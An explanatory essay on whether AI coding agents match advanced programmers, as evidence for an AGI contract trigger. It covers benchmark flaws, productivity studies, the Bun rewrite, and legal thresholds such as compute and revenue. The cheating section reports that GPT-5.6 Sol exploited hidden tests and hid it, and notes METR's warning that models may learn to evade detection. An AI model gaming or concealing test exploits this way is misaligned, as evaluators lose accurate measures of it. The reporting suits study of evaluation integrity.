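Suppose a programmer solves 80 per cent of a set of day-long problems. An agent solves 30 per cent of them on a single attempt, each attempt costs $500, and automatic tests can identify a correct solution. If both are given a day, a company can run 20 copies of the agent, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or more than 99 per cent, which easily beats the programmer. If both are given the same budget, a day's pay for the average American software developer, roughly $560, buys one attempt with a 30 per cent chance of success, far below the programmer's 80 per cent.

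The equal-time result is too generous because it assumes that the attempts are independent. GPT-5 always failed on a third of the tasks near its limit, so there are probably many problems that none of the 20 copies would solve. The example also assumes a reliable automatic test. Without one, somebody must read 20 solutions, and the comparison should include that person's time.

Agents may not cost less than people for the same work. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, more than four times the average developer's daily pay. This doesn't prove that agents cost more, because that researcher may have been running several agents on different jobs, and OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own agents.

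Equal time suits a test of what a system can do, and equal cost suits a test of whether employers would choose it. If a contract used an equal-cost rule, however, the developer could pass the test by cutting its prices without improving the agent. If the price of an attempt fell from $500 to $50, the same agent could make 11 attempts on the same budget, and its chance of success would rise from 30 to about 98 per cent if the attempts were independent.

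## What goes wrong when coding benchmarks are used as proof?

Building a parity test from scratch would take years of programmers' time, so two companies writing a contract would be tempted to name an existing benchmark. In mid-2025, when OpenAI's executives reportedly discussed declaring AGI, the obvious candidate was SWE-bench Verified, which AI developers routinely cited when they launched models. Within about a year, OpenAI told the industry to stop relying on it, then withdrew its support for the replacement it had recommended.

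### How SWE-bench Verified works

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects, whose code anyone can read online. Each problem starts as an issue, a bug report or feature request that the project's programmers have already dealt with. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. It gets credit only if the changed code passes every test in two hidden sets. The first set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct repair. The second set passes on the old code and must still pass afterwards, which catches repairs that break something else.

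The original set had many faulty problems, so OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems. The 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The leading models of early 2025 scored 40 to 52 per cent on this set, according to METR (2026). By February 2026 the best score was 80.9 per cent, up only six points from six months earlier.

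### Faulty answer keys

OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were causing the slowdown. It took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, or 82 problems:

- In 49, the tests insisted on details that the issue didn't mention. One set of tests looks for a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a working repair that uses another name fails.
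- In 26, the tests checked for extra features. In one case the original programmer had fixed three faults at once. The issue describes one of them, but the tests cover all three.
- Seven had other faults.

The 59.4 per cent figure applies to the 138 problems OpenAI checked, which are 27.6 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose them because a strong model kept failing them, so problems that reject correct answers are bound to be more common among them than in the full set. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4 per cent of all 500.

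The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably. Problems with tests weak enough to pass an incomplete fix would probably be among those.

An audit of failures therefore mostly finds faults that lower scores, and removing those faults could change whether a system meets a contract's threshold. Suppose the contract requires 85 per cent, and a system solves 400 of the 500 problems, including 31 of the 82 faulty ones. It scores 80 per cent and fails. If the parties then drop the faulty problems, the same system has solved 369 of 418, or 88 per cent, and passes. A company that wanted to pass would have a good reason to commission that audit but no reason to look for weak tests.

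### Contamination

The 31 in that example comes from GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the Django project, requires a setting called "edit_only" that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django's programmers had added this setting around version 4.1, so the model had information about Django from after the date of the problem.

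Contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench is vulnerable because its problems come from public code, which developers use in huge quantities to train models. To find out how widespread contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of one issue and its fix from only the problem's identification number. OpenAI published examples but no count of the remembered problems, so readers can't subtract them from a model's score.

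Faulty tests make contamination a bigger problem. If a test requires a name that the issue doesn't contain, an agent that reasons well will usually fail, while one that has seen the answer can pass. OpenAI could have argued that faulty tests made its score too low, and Microsoft that contamination made it too high.

### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the benchmark's public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages. The best pass rate on those tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation.

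An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI reviewed those in two ways. Coding agents examined each task and a researcher made the final decision, labelling 200 as broken (27.4 per cent of the public set). Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1 per cent). Both percentages are shares of the whole public set, unlike the 59.4 per cent for SWE-bench Verified. They could be too low, because the reviewers didn't look at the tasks that the filter had passed.

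The best score is hard to reconcile with the audit. If the engineers were right, only 482 of the 731 tasks were sound. The best system passed 80.3 per cent, or 587 tasks, so at least 105 of those must have been broken. Tests that accept incomplete repairs explain some of these passes. The engineers named such tests as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. At least 36 passes must therefore have come on tasks with a different main fault, such as a requirement missing from the instructions. Some of those tasks may also have had weak tests, and a good programmer can sometimes guess a missing requirement from the surrounding code.

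Copying is another possible explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs of past changes to their code.

If two companies had signed a contract in March 2026 that set the threshold at 80 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, the test OpenAI was then recommending, a system would have reached it by July. OpenAI would have withdrawn its recommendation by then, but a judge would probably still have enforced the threshold, as with the Auris milestone.

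### Code that passes and code that people accept

Even a sound test checks only whether a program works. In an open-source project, a maintainer decides whether to merge a programmer's proposed change, called a pull request, into the shared program. Maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated code unchanged.

METR tested how much difference this makes. It had four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the benchmark's problems. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the second half of 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code. They decided whether they would merge each change and gave a reason if they would not.

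METR mixed in 47 fixes by human programmers that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR used that rate as the baseline, so a model with a 34 per cent acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50 per cent.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 points below the automatic score. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the agents' repairs that passed the tests. They rejected many of these for poor style, but some broke other code or did not fix the reported problem.

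The 68 per cent baseline is uncertain, and METR did not include that uncertainty in its margins of error. Because the baseline comes from only 47 human repairs, its 95 per cent interval runs from about 55 to 81 per cent. The model with a raw rate of 34 per cent could therefore have an adjusted score from about 42 to 62 per cent. A contract also couldn't just require that maintainers accept 90 per cent of an agent's work, because human programmers would fail that test too.

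METR does not claim that the agents could not do better. Each agent had one attempt, while a human programmer would usually revise a change after hearing the maintainer's objections. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems, and newer models may do better. However, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to supply.

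A newer benchmark tests whether maintainers would merge a change. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), from a company's research blog, describes how the AI company Cognition had senior open-source maintainers write the criteria. The best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4 per cent on the hardest subset. This score isn't directly comparable with METR's figures, because the tasks are different and Cognition chose the subset for its difficulty. But it suggests that the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers persisted beyond the models of 2025.

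### Cheating

An agent can also pass a benchmark by cheating. METR (2026) counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. On one task, it made a trial submission containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. The model also tried to hide what it had done, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

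If a contract had set its trigger at a 40-hour time horizon, Sol would have both met it and missed it, depending on which of METR's three estimates the parties used:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% interval | Estimate above 40 hours? | Whole interval above 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | No |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | No |
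| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None published | Yes | Unknown |

OpenAI could have cited two of these estimates to claim the trigger had been met, and Microsoft could have cited the third to deny it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from four months earlier, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

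METR's usual method counts cheating as failure, so using it in a contract would produce a clear result of 11.3 hours. Someone would still have to decide which attempts were cheating. Engineers routinely read a program's commit history to understand the program, but an agent that copies the required fix from that history hasn't shown that it can write one. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so OpenAI could have blamed some of the exploits on badly worded instructions.

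An agent that extracts the answer to a programming task has not shown that it can do the task, though finding a hole in a test environment takes skill, which is some reason to count exploits as successes. Leaving these attempts out removes some of the most informative evidence. It left METR with no data on several of its longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

Cheating has since become rare in some models. The startup Gray Swan tested for it in 25 scenarios and found a rate of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. But a low rate is reassuring only if the testers catch most of the cheating. METR warned in its evaluation of Sol that future models with fewer visible faults might have learned to evade detection.

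### Programming contests

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) avoids some of these flaws. Its judges write new problems and keep them secret until the contest starts, so contamination is unlikely. At the world finals in September 2025, OpenAI's models had the same five hours as the university teams and solved all 12 problems, while the best team solved 11. GPT-5 produced 11 of OpenAI's solutions, and an experimental model solved the hardest problem on its ninth submission.

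The result would probably have satisfied a contract that required an AI to beat the best student programmers, though the parties might have disputed whether two models count as one system. It is also good evidence of skill at algorithms, the step-by-step methods that programs use to solve problems.

The contest problems are short. Three students share one computer for five hours, which gives them 15 person-hours for 12 problems, or 75 person-minutes per problem. Ordinary professionals would need much longer and might never solve the hardest ones. Even so, success in the contest is weak evidence that an agent can do work that takes an excellent programmer several weeks.

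The judges also remove most of what makes engineering difficult. Each problem statement specifies the input, the output and the limits on time and memory. Contestants start with an empty file, so they don't have to understand anyone else's program. The judges' computer soon reports whether a submission is right, and contestants can try again with a time penalty. No customer or colleague has to use the program afterwards. The computer doesn't assess style, so the poor style that led METR's maintainers to reject many changes would not have lowered a contestant's score.

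Naam sees a similar bias in AI benchmarks generally. Testers prefer tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, so they tend to choose clear-cut tasks over the messier ones found in real work. Developers can also train models more easily on tasks that a machine can check, so models often do best on the tasks that are easiest to test.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. For example, a school that earns money for exam results may teach to the exam and neglect the subject.

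A coding score is a useful guide while developers raise it mainly by making models better at programming. A contract that attached billions of dollars to the score would give them a reason to raise it in other ways. For example, if OpenAI had paid engineers $2,000 per problem to write 5,000 practice problems in the style of the benchmark, it would have spent $10 million. Bringing the AGI declaration forward by a single month would have been worth nearly $600 million in revenue share. Such practice would not have been dishonest, since it is how models learn, but the score would have risen faster than the model's general ability.

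The developer also chooses the harness and settings. Suppose a contract requires 80 per cent on 500 tasks, and a system's true success rate is 78 per cent. If the tasks are independent, a single run has about a 15 per cent chance of reaching 80 per cent by luck. A company that reported the best of ten runs with slightly different settings would have about an 80 per cent chance if luck affected each run separately. The chance would be lower if scores on the same tasks rose and fell together, as they would tend to. A better harness can also raise the true success rate, sometimes by much more than two points, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

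An outside tester reduces this problem if it is independent. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve its report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. METR therefore advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In a dispute over AGI, Microsoft would have had good reason to reject a report that needed OpenAI's approval.

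OpenAI has been more open about benchmark flaws than this incentive might suggest. It publicly reported serious flaws in two tests on which its models scored well, but no payment depended on either score. If one had, OpenAI would have lost money by admitting that the tests accepted incomplete solutions, and Microsoft by admitting that they rejected correct ones.

### Private, fresh and audited tasks

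Defenders of benchmarks can accept these criticisms and ask for better benchmarks. OpenAI itself recommends having experienced programmers write tasks for testing models instead of adapting them from old projects. If benchmark developers also keep the tasks private, replace them regularly and have them audited, they can fix much of what went wrong with SWE-bench.

Keeping the tasks private is the best remedy for contamination. Even in the public part of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI found less contamination than in SWE-bench Verified. The cases were rare and milder, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word. But a tester usually has to send the tasks to a model running on the developer's computers, so the developer could see them after the first run. The parties would need either a promise that the developer won't keep the tasks or a new set for each attempt.

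Scores on new tasks are hard to compare with earlier scores. If an agent scores 70 per cent in spring and 78 per cent in autumn on a different set, it may have improved, or the autumn tasks may have been easier. To find out, the parties would have to pay programmers to attempt both sets, which is the expense they were tempted to avoid by using an existing benchmark.

Auditing helps, but SWE-bench Verified was itself the product of an audit, and at least 82 of its 500 problems were still faulty. Many faults came to light only when strong models kept failing the same tasks. OpenAI argues that models can now help find such faults earlier and more cheaply, which is plausible, although its agents flagged fewer broken tasks than the engineers did. An audit before the test would therefore miss some faults, but by the time of a later audit, both companies would know the score and which tasks they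 wanted to remove. To limit the effect of this knowledge, they could agree in advance that the auditor will review successes as carefully as failures, without knowing the overall score.

Expert reviewers could catch the bad code that automatic tests miss, but they would also disagree about standards, as the maintainers did when they rejected a third of the human repairs. On METR's task of designing evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were still rated "borderline above the bar", according to Newsroom America. Each party to a dispute would cite whichever judgment supported its case.

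Private, audited tasks could still be too small. The human repairs in METR's sample changed about 17 lines of code on average. Two companies could build a flawless benchmark from repairs of that size, agree on every score, and still disagree about whether a system that passed it was an advanced programmer.

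## Do coding agents match advanced programmers in real work?

Evidence from working software avoids some of the weaknesses of benchmarks, because the programs are full-sized and people have to live with the results. But people use it to support three different claims:

- Agents write most of the code. This is a share of lines or changes, whoever decided what to build.
- Agents speed up programmers. This compares a person who has an agent with the same person without one.
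- Agents replace programmers. This compares an agent under ordinary supervision with a person doing the same job.

Agents could write most of a company's code without speeding anyone up, if programmers spent as long checking the code as they would have spent writing it. Infobae's Spanish-language news article *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) shows how easily writing more code is confused with replacing programmers. Its headline is about agents increasingly replacing programmers, but the study it covers found 30 per cent more lines of code and no significant change in employment.

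### Who writes the code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged at the company in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In January, according to Fortune (2026), a spokesperson gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent, and Boris Cherny, the engineer behind the company's coding agent Claude Code, said AI wrote all of his code.

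Figures from elsewhere are lower, though some are older. Nadella put Microsoft's share at about 30 per cent in April 2025. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 open-source AI projects and found traces of AI-written code in 17 per cent of pull requests by the end of its study period. That is a minimum, because some AI-written code leaves no trace.

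A high share of AI-written code doesn't show that people write less code than before. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports Anthropic's estimate that by the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of that code, the engineer still wrote 1.6 times the total daily output of 2024. If Claude wrote 90 per cent, the engineer wrote 0.8 times that output. Anthropic accepts that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

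### How much faster programmers work

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and task updates, at 718 companies. The companies adopted AI tools at different times, which let the economists separate the effect of adoption from general trends. Agents raised the number of pull requests by 23 per cent, but companies did not complete significantly more of the features they had planned.

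Code review absorbed much of the gain. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, the average review lengthened from 7.03 to 10.48 days. The share of pull requests sent back for corrections almost doubled, and the share of employees doing reviews rose by 14 per cent. Most companies had an AI review tool by March 2026, but these tools were used on only about a tenth of pull requests.

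*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that handed much more of its reviewing to AI, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-written.

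AI may not have caused the whole increase, since other things at the company changed too. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose one developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 34 while those coworkers go from 20 to 24. The developer's output is now 1.7 times its earlier level and the coworkers' is 1.2 times, so the estimated effect of AI is to multiply output by 1.7 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.4.

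Their preferred estimate by this method is 1.46 times, at the level of AI use in April 2026. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Their preferred estimate could be too high, because developers chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it. The company also gave its staff unlimited access to the tools, so the researchers treat its results as an upper bound on what a typical company would see.

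The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this one encourages people to split their work into smaller pieces. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects started since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, a gain that was not statistically significant. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference. Still, companies value senior engineers partly because they understand old, complicated programs, and this is where AI helped least.

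The extra output came with less human review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Programmers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is reassuring, but that measure misses working code that will be hard to maintain.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked beyond pull requests to finished products. They matched each of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with a developer who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work beside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

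| Output per developer | Multiple after adopting all three |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and launching a product. Their model combines the output of each stage with human effort at the next. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows the effect:

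Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

C is the amount of code, H is the human effort spent on reviewing and releasing it, and Y is finished software. All three start at 1, and the exponent of 3 comes from 1/0.25 − 1. If C doubles and H stays the same, Y rises to 1.21. If C rises to 2.8, Y is 1.24, and with unlimited code it never passes 1.26. To ship more than about a quarter more software, a company in this position would also have to speed up review and release.

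Demirer and colleagues examined four large marketplaces for apps and other software. They found more new products in most of them, but no increase in total use during the first three months after launch. The extra products may be worse, or people may take time to find them. The data leave out software that companies build for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

### METR's trials

All these studies rely on inferences about what developers would have done without AI, whereas METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects and were allowed to use AI only on randomly chosen tasks. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, according to the summary quoted by Willison, with a 95 per cent interval of 2 to 39 per cent. They also overestimated how much AI helped them by about 40 percentage points.

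METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took part again, and this time AI reduced their working time by 18 per cent, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the new recruits, the reduction was 4 per cent, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's working time.

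Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, nevertheless think AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than the trial found. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants told METR they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and some developers refused to take part for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many tasks where AI would have saved the most time. Some participants also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to count.

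In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers to estimate how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data display that would have taken far longer by hand but wasn't very important. METR's own staff, who knew about the 40-point error in the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value.

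The field studies and the second trial point to a real speed-up by 2026, and the first trial is now mostly out of date. But a roughly 1.5-fold gain in pull requests, at a company chosen for its favourable conditions, is well below the threefold speed-up people report for themselves.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Fortune (2026), the automated researcher that OpenAI plans for March 2028 would set its own research questions and need less supervision. OpenAI is therefore claiming to have built an assistant, and much of the assistant's work is research rather than programming.

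However, OpenAI also reported that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 60 out of 100 such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 30 without human help. An employer who wanted to leave the agent alone would care about the lower number.

Some of these interventions may have been minor, such as answering a question that a new employee would also ask. But OpenAI concludes that agents need significant steering, especially on complex tasks, so tasks lasting several days probably need more of it. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

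### Moving Bun to another language

The best case for replacement comes from Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version himself in a year, and Anthropic bought the project in December 2025. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes moving all 535,496 lines of it from a language called Zig to Rust, which prevents many errors in handling memory. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 and was the only engineer:

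1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a written guide.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448. One agent wrote the new code and two others looked for faults in it.
3. Agents fixed the errors that stopped the program from being built, then worked through the failing tests until every test passed on six kinds of computer system.
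4. Sumner read much of the new code beside the old, tried the program himself and merged it.

The work took 11 days and about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year. At the average American developer's pay, their wages would have been about $435,000.

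The new version works in practice. Claude Code has used it since June 2026, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside his own copy. The move introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one, an agent left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Neither the reviewing agents nor a test suite with more than a million checks caught the mistake, and real projects exceeded the lower limit.

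Three engineers each working 230 days a year spend 690 working days in total, so one engineer finishing in 11 days is about 60 times as fast. The speedup at the company that He and colleagues studied was about 1.5 times. Much of the difference is probably due to the task. The old program and its tests defined exactly what the new program had to do, so nobody had to work out what customers wanted, and the agents could check their own progress.

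The comparison with three engineers is also generous. Sumner writes that the team would never have spent that year and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. Epoch AI points out more generally that counting the hours a job would have taken without AI overstates the gain when nobody would have done the job that way.

Sumner also did much of an advanced programmer's work. He chose the language and the method, and watched the agents for most of the 11 days. When they began undoing one another's work, he had Claude ban the commands responsible. When they wrote long comments to excuse bad workarounds, he told the reviewing agents to reject them. He wrote the original program, so few people could have supervised the job as well, and he works for the company that sells the model. Bun is therefore excellent evidence that agents can do the work of several programmers under an expert's direction,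 but weak evidence that they can do it without that direction.

If agents were already widely replacing programmers, companies would probably need fewer of them. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in total employment, though their data end in March 2026 and companies may be slow to cut jobs. In the study by He and colleagues, adopting AI raised managers' output of pull requests by about 86 per cent, more than any other group's. This may be a sign of substitution, since managers who had written little code could now do some of a programmer's work themselves.

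### What the reported declaration would have needed

To support the declaration that its executives reportedly discussed, OpenAI would have had to show that its agent did an advanced programmer's work better than the programmer would, with no more direction. Neither the share of code that agents write nor a speed-up shows this, because an engineer could still be leading every project. OpenAI would not have had to show that companies were dismissing programmers, since employers might keep them for other reasons, such as having someone to take responsibility for mistakes.

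The evidence now supports the claim that agents write most of the code at some leading companies and moderately speed up programming more widely. It does not show that they can replace programmers, except perhaps on jobs like Bun's, where a complete set of tests already exists.

OpenAI's case would have been much weaker when the idea surfaced in June 2025. METR was finishing the trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down. The trial didn't compare an agent with a person, and OpenAI might have had a better agent that it hadn't released. But Microsoft could have asked why the developers didn't finish sooner by handing their tasks to an agent, if agents were better than advanced programmers.

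By September 2026, OpenAI could have more easily defended a declaration of AGI as honest by pointing to agents that had completed work lasting several days. Microsoft would have responded with OpenAI's own intervention figure, because the charter definition also requires a system to be "highly autonomous".

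## What can laws and contracts use in place of AGI?

Microsoft and OpenAI could have avoided an argument over the words "highly autonomous" if their contract had depended on something both companies could look up. Laws and contracts already use four substitutes for AGI: the computation used to train a model, the developer's revenue, a dangerous ability in one field, and a fixed date. Each is easier to establish than AGI because it is narrower, but for the same reason it can miss what the drafters were worried about.

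### Compute

Compute thresholds, like the limits on Microsoft's own models in the October 2025 terms, are based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

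California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times higher. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

A developer with 10,000 chips that each sustain 5 × 10^14 operations a second would reach the EU's threshold in about 23 days and California's in about 231. The developer can therefore calculate before a training run whether it will cross either threshold, but outsiders usually have to rely on estimates. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) used such estimates in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* to judge that neither Mistral AI of France nor Cohere of Canada had trained a model above California's threshold.

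Compute is an input, and the same amount can produce very different abilities. With the same training, GPT-6 Astra's standard-harness score on ARC-AGI-3 was more than three times as high at maximum reasoning effort as at low. Training methods also improve. If the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a developer could match a 10^26 model three years later with about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds.

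A developer can stay under a training-compute threshold by training a small model on the answers of a larger one. Splitting training into stages is less useful in California, because SB 53 adds the compute used for later fine-tuning to the original total. The European Commission has more ways to respond to such tactics, since it can change the threshold or designate a model below it. A developer above the EU threshold can also argue that its model doesn't carry systemic risk. In California, a state department reviews the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

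A compute threshold in a contract would be easy to meet on purpose. If Microsoft's rights had ended when OpenAI trained a model with 10^27 operations, OpenAI could have ended them by running its chips for long enough, even if the resulting model was poor. Compute works better as a way for regulators to choose which few developers to examine.

### Revenue

SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. A developer above the compute threshold counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York uses the same $500 million figure.

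Accountants can check revenue, and counting affiliates stops a company from hiding sales in a subsidiary. The revenue test identifies companies that can afford the paperwork, which is a reasonable aim, but a company can build a powerful model before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without a product on sale. The test also lags behind growth, so a developer whose revenue rose from $400 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

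Revenue would be a clearer contractual trigger than the 2023 profit test, which depended on what OpenAI's technology was *capable* of earning. But a developer can raise revenue by selling below cost or by signing up more customers for the same model, so reaching $100 billion in sales would be weak evidence that the technology had changed.

### Dangerous abilities

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do in one named domain. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework has two main levels, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical for cyber attacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also need them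 during development.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model at the Critical cyber level, and it limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI judged its own model, but it gave up sales by restricting access, which makes the judgement more credible than a claim to have reached AGI. The judgement is not conclusive, because a reputation for dangerous power can also be good advertising.

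Anthropic's threshold for research is a sustained doubling, caused by AI, in the pace of the company's own AI research. In its September 2026 system card, the safety document for a new model, Anthropic concluded that this had not happened. Writing code faster is not enough to meet the threshold, since even instantaneous programming sped up the earlier ten-week example by only about 1.7 times.

To measure a doubling, Anthropic has to estimate how fast its research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has met the test, and admitting that it has would bring costly safeguards and public alarm. OpenAI would have had the opposite incentive in a contract dispute, since it stood to gain by declaring AGI.

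Outside tests reduce this problem. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for classified benchmarks of AI models. These are hard to train for, but two companies in a dispute couldn't show the questions to a judge or to their own experts. The order's other main mechanism is a voluntary government review of "covered frontier models" before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

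### Dates

The April 2026 terms between Microsoft and OpenAI replaced AGI with two dates, the end of 2030 for revenue share and the end of 2032 for Microsoft's licence. With fixed dates, the parties don't need evidence or a panel to decide whether the condition has been met.

A fixed date does not depend on how the technology develops. If OpenAI built a system in 2028 that could do most office work, Microsoft would keep its licence for another four years. If progress stalled, Microsoft would still lose it at the end of 2032. Although neither company can move a fixed date, each can shift business from one side of it to the other. For example, OpenAI could offer customers a discount for paying in 2031 instead of 2030.

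Dates are also useful as backstops for other triggers, as in Amazon's contract with OpenAI, where the obligation to buy more shares would have lapsed at the end of 2028.

| Threshold | Who can observe it | What it misses | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
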